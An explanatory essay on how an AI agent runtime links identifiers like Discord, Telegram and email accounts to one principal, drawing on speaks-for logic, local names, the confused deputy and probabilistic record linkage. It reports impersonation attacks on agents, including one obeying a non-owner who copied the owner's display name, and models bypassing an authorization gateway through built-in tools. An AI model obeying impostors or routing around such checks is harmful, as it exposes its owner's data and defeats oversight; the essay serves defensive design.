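# How an AI agent decides that different identifiers belong to the same principal

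## What it means for two identifiers to belong to one principal

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools, such as an email account, a file store or a payment system, that it uses on somebody's behalf. The software around the model, called the agent runtime, receives messages, builds the model's prompt and executes the model's tool calls. People can reach one agent by many routes, and an instruction from its owner should carry more weight than the same words from a stranger, so something has to determine who sent each message. Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from computer security, where people have worked on versions of it since several users first shared one machine. A principal is a party whose instructions carry authority, and the owner of a personal agent is the principal with the highest authority over it. An identifier is a label under which a request arrives,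 such as an email address or a chat user ID.

Suppose Alice runs a small company and has such an agent. The runtime holds four identifiers for her: her work email address, her phone number, her Telegram account, and the certificate on her laptop, a cryptographic credential that proves the laptop's identity. One day, a Discord account with the display name "Alice" messages the agent for the first time and asks for the company's payroll file. The sender could be Alice, who has just joined Discord, or anyone else who knows her name.

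### Control, belonging and authority

Whether the file should go out depends on three separate questions:

1. Does the sender control this Discord account?
2. Does the account belong to Alice?
3. May Alice have this file sent?

Authentication means checking control of an identifier. Account linking means recording that two accounts, such as a Discord account and a Telegram account, belong to one principal. Authorization means deciding whether a principal may have a particular action carried out.

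Writers on agents often work with two questions instead. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for a gateway that checks an agent's tool calls, Kodathala asks who is making the request and whether that caller may perform the action. South's *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, likewise uses authentication to establish the "who" and leaves the rest to authorization. But establishing the "who" takes two steps. With the laptop certificate, the step from device to person is easy to overlook because the company took it when it issued the laptop. Nobody has linked the Discord account to a person, so a correct password doesn't show which Alice, if any, typed it. The US standards institute, NIST, separates the steps in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). There, authentication means proving control of an authenticator, such as a password or a key, that is already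 bound to an account, and "authenticator binding" is the separate act of tying the two together.

A few messages to Alice's agent show how the answers differ. One is from a sender who has carried out a SIM swap, which means getting a victim's phone number moved to a SIM card the attacker controls.

| Message | Sender controls the identifier | Identifier belongs to Alice | Alice may have this done |
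|---|---|---|---|
| Alice asks for the payroll file from her new Discord account | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A stranger asks for it from his own Discord account, under the name Alice | Yes | No | Yes |
| A stranger asks for it in an email with a forged copy of her work address | No | Yes | Yes |
| A thief asks for it by text message after a SIM swap | Yes | On file, but no longer in fact | Yes |
| Alice asks from her laptop for an employee's medical record | Yes | Yes | No |

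The agent should grant only the request in the first message. Each of the others would succeed against a system that checks two of the columns carefully and takes the remaining one for granted. The case of the stranger on Discord has a real precedent. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which twenty researchers tried to break live agents. One agent obeyed a non-owner who had merely changed his display name to the owner's and opened a new private channel. Discord had authenticated the sender's account correctly, but the agent wrongly linked that account to the owner.

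Even control is less clear-cut than it looks. In *Security Engineering*, Anderson asks what Bob learns when "Alice authenticates herself to Bob", since Carol may have borrowed Alice's card, David may have stolen her phone, and Eve may have hacked her laptop. Checking a credential verifies only the credential, so the identity of the person using it has to be inferred. NIST acknowledges this limit when people deliberately share their secrets, which very few technical controls can detect.

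NIST uses "identifier" only for something that is never reassigned to another entity within its context. A display name does not meet that standard, and a phone number is doubtful because carriers reissue numbers. Both are identifiers in the looser everyday sense, so the stricter kind can be called a stable identifier, meaning one that its issuer does not let users change or transfer to someone else. The user ID behind each Discord display name is stable, so a runtime can use it to recognise the same Discord account next week, but not to connect that account with Alice's Telegram account.

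### A human is not a principal

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, define a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorizations, and so as "the unit of accountability". That definition doesn't require one principal per person. Anderson's list of possible principals includes roles, devices, communication channels and compounds such as Alice and Bob acting together, or Bob acting for Alice in her absence. A role, such as officer of the watch on a ship, may pass from one person to the next. When several people use one principal, Saltzer and Schroeder call it a "protection group".

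The converse case, in which one human has several principals, causes more trouble for an agent. Say that Alice's company sells software, and she also subscribes to it privately for her family. She may reset any customer's password as administrator and change her own payment card as a customer. If the company's support agent learns that her private and work email addresses belong to the same woman and therefore gives both the same powers, anyone who reads the family inbox can reset any customer's password. The agent correctly identified the human but wrongly concluded that both addresses should have the same authority. Even without an attacker, Alice has good reason to want the separation, because it stops her from doing something as administrator that she meant to do as a customer.

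Two principals can share one identifier. Microsoft's *Which account do you want to use?* covers people with two accounts under a single email address, one for work or school and one personal. An employer's IT department usually creates the work account, while the personal one may have been created automatically when the user signed up for Xbox or Skype. Microsoft does not synchronise user information between the two, and someone who tries to use a personal account with a business service gets an error. An agent that compared the addresses as strings would find an exact match, even though the accounts are two different principals.

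Which principal Alice counts as can also depend on where she writes. Claude Tag is Anthropic's agent for the workplace chat service Slack. According to Anthropic's *How agent identity works*, the agent acts through its own service accounts in a shared channel, and what it can do there does not depend on who asked. In a direct message, it acts with the user's own account and credentials. So Alice, with one Slack account, has the channel's permissions when she writes in the channel and her own when she writes in a direct message. The channel works much like a protection group, since the agent only needs to determine that the writer is a member, not whether she is Alice or Bob.

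Two identifiers belong to one principal when the same party, in the same role, is answerable for instructions that arrive under either. Equal permissions are not enough, since two administrators can have identical powers and still be held to account separately. A shared human is not enough either, since one person can act in different roles. Anderson comes close to this definition when he reserves "identity" for cases where two principals have different names but one person, or one piece of equipment, stands behind both. He adds that people often misuse the word to mean simply a name.

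### False merges and false splits

A system that links identifiers can mistakenly treat two principals as one (a false merge) or one principal as two (a false split).

The usual harm from a false merge is that one person sees or does what only the other should. This can happen in OpenClaw, an open-source agent runtime that connects a language model to chat applications. By default, it puts all direct messages into one session, meaning one running conversation with one history. That suits an agent with a single user, but OpenClaw's *Session management* warns that if several people can write to the agent, "Alice's private messages would be visible to Bob". This can happen without an attacker, since Bob may ask an innocent question and the model will answer it with Alice's conversation in its context.

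The developers recommend a different setting for such cases, under which the runtime keeps a separate session for each combination of channel and sender. Alice's messages then stay out of the conversation the model uses to answer Bob. But the runtime also treats Alice on Telegram and Alice on Discord as two people, so the agent on Discord has no memory of what she arranged on Telegram an hour ago. To fix this, the operator can list each person's identifiers in a table. OpenClaw's *Channel docking*, the guide to a feature that the project has since removed, gives an example that groups a Telegram ID and a Discord ID under the name "alice". The table is still in use. If the operator enters the wrong Discord ID, the runtime again treats two people as one, in this case Alice and a stranger.

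A false split can lose context or, worse, lock the owner out. If Alice's phone and laptop are stolen, she might use Discord on a borrowed computer to ask the agent to freeze the company's bank card. The agent would refuse because it has no record that the Discord account is hers. Less obviously, if Alice withdraws a permission by email but the runtime treats her Telegram account as a different principal, whatever she allowed over Telegram may stay in force.

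Guarding against one of these errors makes the other more likely. If Alice is locked out, any way for her to return has to accept her without the identifiers she has lost, and an impostor can try the same method. Refusing every unfamiliar account prevents one kind of false merge, but it also locks out the real owner when she most needs the agent.

### Where the decision can be made

One place is an identity provider, a service that authenticates users and vouches for them to other services. Federation is when one service accepts another's statement about who a user is, as when people sign in to a shop with their Google account. South recommends that services leave authentication and authorization to an identity provider or a dedicated authorization server, and notes that this works best within a single domain of trust, such as one company. The provider at Alice's company can vouch for her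 work email address and laptop, but it has no record of her Discord account unless somebody adds one. South also finds that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by several people with different permissions.

The next candidate is the agent runtime, where messages from unrelated services first come together. OpenClaw's table sits here, as do commercial tools such as Twilio's *Identity Resolution*, which links a person's phone number and email address to a single profile. Before comparing identifiers, the tool converts email addresses to lower case and phone numbers to one international format, and so decides which variants count as the same identifier. For chat accounts, it relies on whatever string the business's application passes in.

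Linking identifiers in the runtime does not necessarily grant authority, though. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* states that the key which selects a session only routes messages and is not an authorization token. Everyone who can message a tool-enabled agent shares the agent's tool authority, so separate sessions for Alice and Bob do not give them different powers. Separate sessions do not keep their conversations private from each other either, because by default an agent with tools that runs outside a sandbox can search and read every session on the installation, including other users' transcripts. The project advises people who do not trust each other to run separate installations.

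The runtime can also require a step-up check, an extra proof of identity before a riskier action. It might prompt Alice to confirm from her laptop that the payroll file should go to the Discord account. If she does, the agent can send the file on the laptop's authority without deciding whose Discord account it is.

The remaining option is the language model, which judges from the message and whatever the runtime has put into the prompt about the sender. Kodathala believes that most deployed systems leave both of his questions to the model. He tested fifteen models on eight attack scenarios drawn from *Agents of Chaos*, and the models he could evaluate fully refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The most expensive model refused half. The results show that one model may send a file in response to a message that another refuses, but eight scenarios are too few to predict how any model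 would fare against real attackers.

His alternative moves the decision to a separate machine that the agent cannot alter. Each user signs every message with a secret key, and a tool call goes through only if it refers to a recently verified message and the user's policy allows the action. With this gateway in place, none of the attacks succeeded against any of the fifteen models. Neither a display name nor a claim in the text that the owner approved can authorize an action. Someone still had to decide that the key belonged to Alice when she received it, and the design assumes that the key reached her and has stayed secret. It also assumes that the agent can act only through the gateway. In trials with two runtimes whose built-in tools remained switched on, the model used those tools and bypassed the gateway.

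OpenClaw's developers would similarly decide first who can talk to the agent and then where it can act, and they assume that the model can be manipulated.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Theory can show what follows from a given set of links, for instance that anyone who can edit the linking table can in effect speak as Alice, but not whether an entry in the table is true. Tests of deployed systems can show that particular products had a flaw when they were tested. Audits of code and documentation show which identifier a runtime stores and compares, but not whether anyone has exploited a weak choice of identifier. Incident reports prove that a failure happened and sometimes show how much damage it did, but victims and companies report unevenly, so the reports are not a reliable measure of how often failures happen. Experiments can measure failure rates, but only for the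 models, prompts and attacks that the experimenter picked.

Shapira and colleagues point out that one concrete counterexample under realistic conditions is often enough to demonstrate a vulnerability, and Anderson remarks that engineers learn much more from one collapsed bridge than from all the bridges that hold. A single case doesn't show how common a failure is, however. Kodathala classed seven of the eleven case studies in *Agents of Chaos* as failures of identity or authorization at their core. That proportion partly reflects the choice of attacks, because the researchers who ran the studies were trying to break the agents and impersonation was one of the methods they tried.

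## Logical rules for when one identifier speaks for another

Researchers at the computer company Digital Equipment Corporation worked on a similar problem around 1990. A single machine's operating system records which user started each program, but on a network, a request may pass through several machines before it reaches a file server, and the server has to determine who is responsible for it. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) gives a small set of logical rules for this and describes a system based on them, which fifty of the company's researchers used. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems* (Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, 1992) develops the mathematics. The rules also apply to Alice's agent because they cover anything on which a message can arrive.

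### Statements and the speaks-for relation

The logic treats both people and channels as principals. A channel is whatever brings a message into the computer, such as a wire, an encryption key or, in Alice's case, a Telegram account. Only a channel can make a statement to a computer directly, because anything a person says to a program passes through keyboards and networks. The agent therefore receives messages on Alice's Telegram account or under her laptop's key, and has to infer from them what Alice says.

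Lampson and colleagues use "A says s" to mean that we can proceed as though A had uttered s, even if A is absent and has never seen s. They also treat requests as statements, so "read file foo" becomes "it would be a good thing to read file foo".

The central relation is "A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B. It obeys this rule:

*If A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s.*

Formally, A speaks for B (written A ⇒ B) when A is the same principal as "A and B", the principal that says only what A and B both say. Everything A says, B therefore says too. If A speaks for B and B speaks for C, then A speaks for C. But if A speaks for B, B does not necessarily speak for A. So Alice's Telegram account and her laptop can both speak for her without the Telegram account speaking for the laptop. The agent can therefore link both to Alice and still follow a rule that it may change bank details only on instructions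 from the laptop, provided the runtime records each as speaking for Alice and does not treat them as interchangeable.

Abadi and colleagues add "A controls s", which means that if A says s, then s holds. It expresses trust in A on one matter. With it, the three questions about the payroll request become three premises:

1. Discord says "send the payroll file".
2. Discord ⇒ Alice.
3. Alice controls "send the payroll file".

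"Discord" here means the new Discord account. Authentication supplies the first premise, account linking the second and authorization the third. The first two together imply "Alice says 'send the payroll file'", and adding the third implies that the agent should send it. If any of the three is missing, the conclusion doesn't follow. Lampson and colleagues count account linking as part of authentication too.

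### How a new account comes to speak for Alice

Why should anyone believe that a channel speaks for Alice? Only because Alice, or someone who speaks for her, tells us so, according to Lampson and colleagues. They call the corresponding rule the handoff axiom:

*If B says (A ⇒ B), then A ⇒ B.*

B can authorize A to speak for it. The justification is that A could instead ask B to repeat each statement, with the same result, as long as B is competent and reachable.

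Suppose Alice sends the agent a signed message from her laptop, giving her new Discord account's user ID and declaring the account to be hers. The derivation then goes as follows:

1. Laptop ⇒ Alice. (The company recorded this when it issued the laptop.)
2. Laptop says (Discord ⇒ Alice). (This is the signed message.)
3. Alice says (Discord ⇒ Alice), from 1 and 2 by the speaks-for rule.
4. Discord ⇒ Alice, from 3 by handoff.
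5. Discord says "send the payroll file". (The request arrives.)
6. Alice says "send the payroll file", from 4 and 5 by the speaks-for rule.

Somebody other than Alice can also vouch for the account. Abadi and colleagues consider a certification authority, an organisation that signs statements about which key belongs to whom. They add the premise that the authority controls statements of the form "this key speaks for Alice". In the simplest system that Lampson and colleagues describe, everyone trusts the authority to speak for every named principal. This broader trust makes little difference because, as they point out, an authority that can say which channels are Alice's could already name a channel of its own and send messages as Alice.

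Suppose the only evidence is a message from the Discord account itself: "This is Alice, on my new account." In the notation, Discord says (Discord ⇒ Alice). Handoff requires Alice to say this, and we can treat the account's statement as hers only if we already accept that Discord ⇒ Alice, which is what we are trying to establish. More messages from the same account don't help, because each adds only another statement that begins "Discord says".

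No derivation can show that the Discord account speaks for Alice if the only premises are that the account says so, that the laptop speaks for Alice, and that Alice can hand off her authority. The proof uses possible worlds, with which Abadi and colleagues interpret their calculus. Each principal has a set of links between worlds, and says s in a given world if s is true in every world its links lead to from there. A speaks for B if A's links include all of B's. Suppose there is a single world, Alice and the laptop each have a link from that world to itself, and the Discord account has no links. The account then says every statement, as an impostor might, because there is no linked world in which a statement could be false. It therefore says that it speaks for Alice, but it does not speak for her because it lacks her link. All three premises are true in this model and the conclusion is false.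 Since the axioms are sound, the conclusion cannot be derived from those premises.

To accept the claim, an agent would need a further axiom that every account speaks for whomever it says it speaks for. The agent in *Agents of Chaos* that trusted a changed display name behaved as if it had this axiom. A language model that devises its own identity test also relies on an extra assumption. If it asks a question about last week's meeting, for example, it assumes that only Alice knows the answer.

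Even a genuine statement from an accepted identifier has to name the new account. Lampson and colleagues warn against the wording "the channel that carries this message speaks for A", because an attacker can copy the message to another channel. If Alice signed a note that read "whichever account sends you this note is mine", anyone who obtained the note could send it from their own account. The note has to give the new account's user ID, because another account could use the same display name.

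Many services link accounts by sending a code to an identifier already on file and having the user type it into the new account. Unlike in the derivation above, no message from the old identifier names the new one, so the inference depends on Alice being the only person who could read the code. Lampson and colleagues distinguish a channel's integrity (we know who can send on it) from its secrecy (we know who can receive on it), but they say little about secrecy. If Alice reads the code out to a caller who pretends to be from her bank, the caller can enter it and the service will link his account to her. If Alice instead approves a particular user ID from her laptop, that produces the statement that handoff needs, although a liar might still persuade her to approve the wrong one.

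Handoff is also unsafe for some principals, such as groups. Suppose each member of a group called Staff speaks for it. If Bob, a member, says that a stranger speaks for Staff, then Staff says so too, and handoff makes the stranger a member. For this reason, Abadi and colleagues don't adopt handoff as a general axiom. Lampson and colleagues keep it for simplicity but concede in a footnote that it is too powerful when the principal is a group. An agent in a shared chat channel should allow handoff for Alice but not for "members of this channel", because otherwise any member could admit outsiders.

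### Quoting, roles and joint principals

"A quoting B", written A|B, is the principal that says s when A says that B says s. B may never have said s, since A could be mistaken or lying. If Bob writes to the agent that Alice wants him to have the payroll file, the agent has only Bob's statement quoting Alice.

Quoting also describes chat messages more exactly. Discord delivers messages from many accounts to the agent and labels each with a user ID, so when Alice's account sends a message, the agent strictly receives a statement from Discord's service quoting that account. Lampson and colleagues treat this as multiplexing, in which one channel carries several subchannels, and they note that the subchannels are no more trustworthy than the main channel. An attacker who could forge Discord's deliveries to the agent could therefore impersonate any Discord user.

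If Alice delegates authority to Bob, he can have more than he gets by quoting her. The logic represents this with a separate principal, "Bob for Alice". Alice states that Bob, when he quotes her, speaks for "Bob for Alice", and Bob accepts by making the same statement. Lampson and colleagues require both steps because the resulting requests draw on both people's authority. An access rule can let "Bob for Alice" move Alice's meetings but not see the payroll. Token exchange, in which a service swaps one login credential for another, can preserve both names.

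A role is a way for a principal to limit its own authority. "Alice as Administrator" is Alice quoting the role Administrator, with the extra axiom that Alice speaks for Alice in any of her roles. The reverse does not hold. This solves the earlier problem of Alice's two email addresses. The runtime can record these links:

- Work email ⇒ Alice as Administrator
- Family email ⇒ Alice as Customer

If only "Alice as Administrator" controls password resets, a request from the family inbox yields "Alice as Customer says 'reset the password'", and no rule turns that into a statement by "Alice as Administrator". The runtime has recognised that both addresses belong to Alice without giving them the same powers. If it had recorded Family email ⇒ Alice instead, the family inbox could authorise the reset, because whatever speaks for plain Alice speaks for her in every role.

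Joint principals make authority harder to exercise. "Alice and Bob" says s only if Alice says s and Bob says s, though they may do so separately. A company can require this joint principal to approve large payments. It can also require two of Alice's identifiers, by recording that her laptop and phone together speak for Alice as Paymaster but neither does so alone. A thief with only the phone then cannot make a payment.

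In the logic, "Alice and Alice" is the same as Alice. If she approves a payment by email and again on Telegram, and both identifiers speak for her, only one person has approved it. A runtime that counts approving accounts and has failed to link these two (a false split) would count her as two people, which would defeat a rule that requires two approvers.

### Whose "Alice"?

The derivations so far assume that everyone means the same person by "Alice". Rivest and Lampson (1996) drop that assumption in *SDSI*, which proposes a Simple Distributed Security Infrastructure that needs no worldwide directory. Its principals are public keys, which anyone can use to check signatures made with the matching private keys. Each principal keeps its own list of names for other principals, so the one you call alice-smith may differ from the one I call alice-smith. People can still use one another's names,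 since "bob's alice" refers to whichever key Bob has listed as alice.

In *SPKI Certificate Theory*, Ellison, Frantz and colleagues (1999) adopted these local names for the Simple Public Key Infrastructure, an experimental design for internet certificates. They explain that a computer needs both the string of characters in a name and the name space, the list in which the name is defined. They identify that list by its owner's public key.

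The company directory, Bob's phone contacts and Discord may each contain an "Alice". Discord users choose their own display names, so the name there shows only what the sender calls themselves. An agent that matches it against the directory is comparing entries from two lists with different owners, and the same spelling is no evidence that they refer to one person. To be usable, a principal's name has to include the list it comes from, as in "the company directory's Alice".

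Ellison and colleagues see a particular danger in unique identifiers that contain a person's ordinary name. Someone scanning a list will notice the familiar name and pay less attention to the rest, and an attacker can exploit the resulting mistakes. Ellison and colleagues therefore prefer a uniform identifier, such as a long number. Lampson and colleagues, however, argue that people can't understand keys or unique identifiers, and somebody has to be able to read the access rules. A runtime can reasonably store both a number and a name, comparing the number and showing people the name.

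A linked name changes when the name it refers to changes. If an agent defines its "finance director" as the company directory's finance director, the agent's entry changes whenever the company appoints someone new. This is useful when the name stands for a role, but when it stands for a particular person, it lets whoever runs the directory substitute another key without the agent's owner noticing.

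Rivest and Lampson insist that a person must manually accept another individual's key under a local name, because weighing the evidence about who owns the key takes judgment. They expect a typical user to do this perhaps five to twenty times and to reach everyone else through linked names. The rules of the logic can use the premise Laptop ⇒ Alice, but someone has to make the same kind of judgment to establish it.

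The exact meaning of local names proved hard to state. Abadi (1998) proposed a logic for them. In *A Logic for SDSI's Linked Local Name Spaces*, Halpern and van der Meyden argued that his logic allows conclusions that do not follow from SDSI's own name-lookup procedure, and they proposed another. The dispute matters in practice because an auditor who used too permissive a logic could conclude that two names refer to one principal when the software would never connect them.

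### The confused deputy

An agent can link every account correctly and still act on the wrong person's authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The company's compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could collect usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the compiler's directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

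The user had been identified correctly. According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to specify which one applied to a given request. It was supposed to write statistics on its own authority and debugging output on the user's. In the notation of Lampson and colleagues, the operating system received "Compiler says 'write to the billing file'" when the accurate request was "Compiler for User says 'write to the billing file'". The system would have refused the second request because the user had no right to that file.

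Alice's agent is open to the same failure. Suppose Alice has given it access to the payroll folder, and Bob asks it to summarise a document there. The file store checks the agent's credentials and returns the document. The runtime had correctly identified Bob as the requester, but the file store never received that information.

Tymshare first added a command that let a program "switch hats" to choose between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and there were other kinds of authority besides file access. Hardy came to favour capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and authorize the holder to use it. A user who wanted debugging output would have to supply a capability for the destination, so a user without one for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

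Hardy believes that access lists cannot solve the problem. Lampson and colleagues keep access lists but allow compound principals such as "Agent for Bob" on them, which gives the file store the information that the compiler could not express. This works only if the agent puts the right name on each request. If the language model chooses the name, a misleading message might cause it to write "for Alice", so the runtime should fill in the name from the account on which the request arrived. Capabilities would need similar care, because a model that held both Alice's and Bob's could pick the wrong one. *Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) provides a precedent for this division of labour, in which a component of the operating system manages principals and credentials, and applications use it through a narrow interface.

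### Stolen, outdated and doubtful links

Lampson and colleagues assume that they can trust the encrypted channels, the hardware and the operating system on each machine, and their theory works out what follows from that assumption. After a SIM swap, an agent that still holds the premise Phone ⇒ Alice can validly derive "Alice says 'send the payroll file'" from the thief's text message. Cryptographic keys have the same weakness. Ellison and colleagues remark that once a private key escapes its owner's control, a basic premise of public-key cryptography no longer holds.

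Handoff can prolong the effects of such a theft. While the thief has the number, he can use it to declare that his own chat account speaks for Alice. She may recover the number the next day, but his account remains in the table. To remove it, the runtime would have to know that it accepted the account because of a statement made from her number, and a plain table of linked accounts doesn't record this. Lampson and colleagues suggest writing the proof behind each access decision into the audit trail. If the runtime kept such proofs for its links, it could find every link that depended on the phone number.

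A better defence is to keep the phone from linking accounts at all. Lampson and colleagues mention qualified versions of the speaks-for relation that cover only certain statements, and Howell and Kotz, in *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains*, extend the calculus to support restricted delegation. Alice's phone could then speak for her about her calendar but not about payments or new accounts. Ellison and colleagues attach permissions directly to keys, so the decision does not depend on names. If one statement grants permission to a name and another binds that name to a key, an attacker who corrupts the issuer of either statement can gain access. When permission is granted directly to a key, a mistake about the name may hamper a later investigation but does not give anyone access.

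Revoking a link is awkward because adding a statement to the logic never cancels an earlier conclusion. If Alice says that the Discord account no longer speaks for her, the old premises still imply that it does. Someone has to withdraw a premise and any copies of it. Lampson and colleagues handle this outside the formal rules by giving each premise a lifetime, so that a conclusion expires with its shortest-lived premise. In their system, a handoff typically lasted about thirty minutes before it needed refreshing. Refreshing requires a source that is always online, and they found it very hard to make a source both highly available and highly secure. So they split the job between an offline authority that signs long-lived statements and an online one that countersigns them for short periods. An attacker who takes over only the online authority can delay a revocation but cannot create a false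 link.

The main alternative is a published list of revoked credentials. Ellison and colleagues describe early designs in which an attacker could keep a revoked credential in use by blocking delivery of the newest list. Their own rules require dated lists and reject a credential that depends on a list if no current one is available. The issuer still has to decide how long others may keep acting on a statement it knows to be false. Ron Rivest argued that the party accepting a credential should instead decide how fresh the evidence must be, because that party takes the risk. His view suits an agent well, since the agent might accept yesterday's confirmation of Alice's Discord account for a question about her calendar but demand a new one for the payroll file.

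Blocking someone is harder still, because one principal can have several names or keys. If Bob leaves the company and Alice blocks his Slack account, the agent may continue to obey messages from his phone number. To block Bob himself, the runtime must already have linked all his identifiers, and he has no reason to help with that.

The logic also has no degrees of confidence. A premise is either accepted or absent, so a company-issued certificate and a phone number that Alice typed into a form two years ago support equally firm conclusions. These designs come closest to a graded judgment when they count keys or signatures. PGP, an encryption program from 1991, let many people sign the statement that a key belonged to a named person, on the theory that they would not all be corrupt. Ellison and colleagues allow rules that require, say, any two of three keys to agree. But a count gives the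 phone as much weight as the laptop, and it protects Alice only if the identifiers fail independently. If her email provider resets passwords by text message, a thief who takes her phone number can soon control two of the three identifiers.

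## The probability that two identifiers match and the cost of a mistake

Statisticians faced the problem of unequal evidence when they began to merge large files of personal records. A hospital record and a tax record may have the same surname and birth year but different addresses, and someone has to decide whether they describe the same person. Counting matching fields can leave ties, and the Statistical Society of Canada notes that a single miscoded value can break a correct link or create a false one. Probabilistic record linkage also considers which fields match. An agent could use the same idea to treat a phone number as weaker evidence than a laptop certificate, a distinction that the speaks-for relation cannot express.

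### Match weights and two thresholds

Two statisticians at Canada's Dominion Bureau of Statistics worked out the mathematics in 1969. Fellegi and Sunter, in *Theory for Record Linkage*, compare pairs of records, one from each file, and note which fields agree, disagree or are missing. For each possible result they need two probabilities:

- *m* is the probability of that result if both records describe the same person.
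- *u* is the probability of that result if they describe different people.

The likelihood ratio *m/u* measures how strongly the result favours a match. A ratio above 1 is evidence for a match, a ratio below 1 is evidence against it, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way.

If a fraction *f* of the people in each file have a particular surname, two records of the same person both show it with a probability of about *f*, and records of two different people both show it with a probability of about *f*². The ratio of these probabilities is about 1/*f*, so agreement on a surname gives a ratio of 100 if one person in 100 has it and 10,000 if one person in 10,000 does. If spelling mistakes and name changes affect 3% of true matches, disagreement on the surname gives a ratio of about 0.03. A missing surname gives a ratio of 1.

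Fellegi and Sunter assume that, once we know whether two records match, an error or coincidence in one field doesn't change the probability of one in another. The ratios for separate fields can therefore be multiplied, or their logarithms added. The logarithm of each ratio is that field's match weight. In base 10, the common surname adds 2 to the total, the rare one adds 4, a disagreement subtracts about 1.5 and a missing surname adds nothing.

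To turn a total weight into a decision, Fellegi and Sunter first fix two error rates: the share of non-matching pairs they will tolerate linking (false merges) and the share of matching pairs they will tolerate rejecting (false splits). They rank the possible comparison results from highest to lowest likelihood ratio, then accept results as links from the top until they reach the first error rate and reject results from the bottom until they reach the second. Pairs that fall between the two resulting thresholds are "possible links", which a person has to examine. They prove that no other rule with the same error rates leaves fewer pairs for review. Manual review is expensive, and they doubt the usefulness of a linkage process that leaves many pairs undecided.

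### When the sender chooses the evidence

In this model, records of one person differ because someone made a mistake when reporting or typing a detail, and records of two people agree by coincidence. But an impostor makes them agree on purpose. Suppose that one Discord user in 10,000 has Alice's full name as a display name. (This number and all the others about Alice in this section are illustrative.) A matching name then has a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 for Alice against a randomly chosen stranger. But anyone who wants to pass for Alice will copy her name every time, so the ratio for Alice against an impostor is about 1. The rarity of her name doesn't help, because an impostor can copy a rare name as easily as a common one.

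An impostor can also leave out whatever would count against him. Giving a missing field no weight is reasonable if a clerk lost it for reasons unrelated to the match. But suppose an agent allows a ratio of 5 for each correct fact about Alice's work and ignores any the sender doesn't mention. An impostor who knows three facts out of ten will mention those three and get a combined ratio of 125. If the agent instead asked about one of the ten at random, he would fail seven times in ten, and the agent could count the failure against him.

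The ratio of 125 also assumes that the three facts are independent, although an impostor might have found all of them in one forwarded email. Fellegi and Sunter believed that linkage tolerates departures from independence quite well if the files contain enough identifying information. But they had ordinary errors in mind, and an attacker looks for cases in which one theft yields several matches. They also say that weights can be reused on another occasion only if the processes that generate the records have not changed, and impostors change those processes as soon as they learn which evidence an agent accepts.

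An agent therefore needs to estimate *u* for people trying to impersonate Alice, which is very hard to do for personal facts. *The 2FA Illusion* (Wang, Arora and Reiter, 2025), a study of how websites check logins, does not count a name, birth date or social security number as a layer of security, partly because it is hard to determine what an attacker already knows. In the terms used here, it gives such facts a ratio of 1. Control of a channel is easier to assess because researchers can test, for example, how often an impostor succeeds in a SIM swap.

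### The Discord account in numbers

The rule of Fellegi and Sunter does not depend on how common matches are, because each of their error rates concerns only matching pairs or only non-matching pairs. They point out that this would change under a general loss function. An agent deciding whether to obey one message does need a starting probability, or prior. Bayes' rule then gives the updated odds:

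*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

Suppose the agent believes that 20% of new accounts claiming to be Alice are hers, which gives prior odds of 0.25 (one to four). The sender mentions the name of a confidential project. Half of genuine senders would do this but only a tenth of impostors could, so the likelihood ratio is 5. The agent then emails a code to Alice's work address and asks the sender to type it into Discord. It gets the code back from 95% of genuine senders, and the rest can't get at their email or don't bother. It also gets the code back from the 2% of impostors who have broken into the mailbox or tricked Alice into reading it out. The likelihood ratio for the code is 0.95/0.02, or 47.5.

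The odds rise from 0.25 to 1.25 and then to about 59.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.983. The same calculation is easier to follow with 1,000 messages:

| | From Alice | From impostors | Share from Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Sender knows the project name | 100 | 80 | 56% |
| Sender also enters the code | 95 | 1.6 | 98.3% |

The code provides most of the evidence. Without the project name, the probability of a match would still be 0.92. If the sender knows the project name but fails to enter the code, the probability falls to about 0.06.

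The last row assumes that impostors who know the project name are no better than other impostors at getting the code. But they may have learned the name by reading Alice's email. Of the 800 impostors, 16 (2%) can answer the code, and if all 16 also know the project name, then 16 reach the last row instead of 1.6. The share of messages from Alice drops to 95 out of 111, or 0.86. This happens because more impostors pass both tests, even though the prior and the success rate of each test are unchanged.

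The prior is the least certain of these numbers, and it should depend on the request. An impostor has more reason to ask for the payroll file than for the time of tomorrow's meeting, so a sensitive request is some evidence that the sender is not Alice.

### How sure the agent has to be

Let *p* be the probability that the sender is Alice, *B* the benefit of serving her compared with refusing, and *L* the loss from obeying an impostor. If the agent acts, it gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *L* with probability 1 − *p*. If it refuses, it gains and loses nothing. Acting is better when

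*pB* > (1 − *p*)*L*, which rearranges to *p* > *L*/(*L* + *B*).

Suppose *B* is 1. For a request such as moving a meeting, where obeying an impostor might do 20 times as much harm as serving Alice does good, the threshold is 20/21, or 0.952. For the payroll file, with a loss of 10,000, it is 0.9999. The agent may therefore move the meeting for the sender whose probability of being Alice is 0.983, but not send the file. The difference is clearer in odds, which must exceed *L*/*B*. The sender's odds are 59, and the agent needs more than 20 for the meeting and more than 10,000 for the file. If the project name and the code both came from the mailbox, the odds are only about 6 and the agent should refuse both requests.

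Recording the Discord account as Alice's needs more certainty than answering one message from it, because the runtime will also use the link for later requests. The loss to consider is therefore the worst that any of those requests could cause. With a match probability of 0.983, the agent can move the meeting without adding the account to its table.

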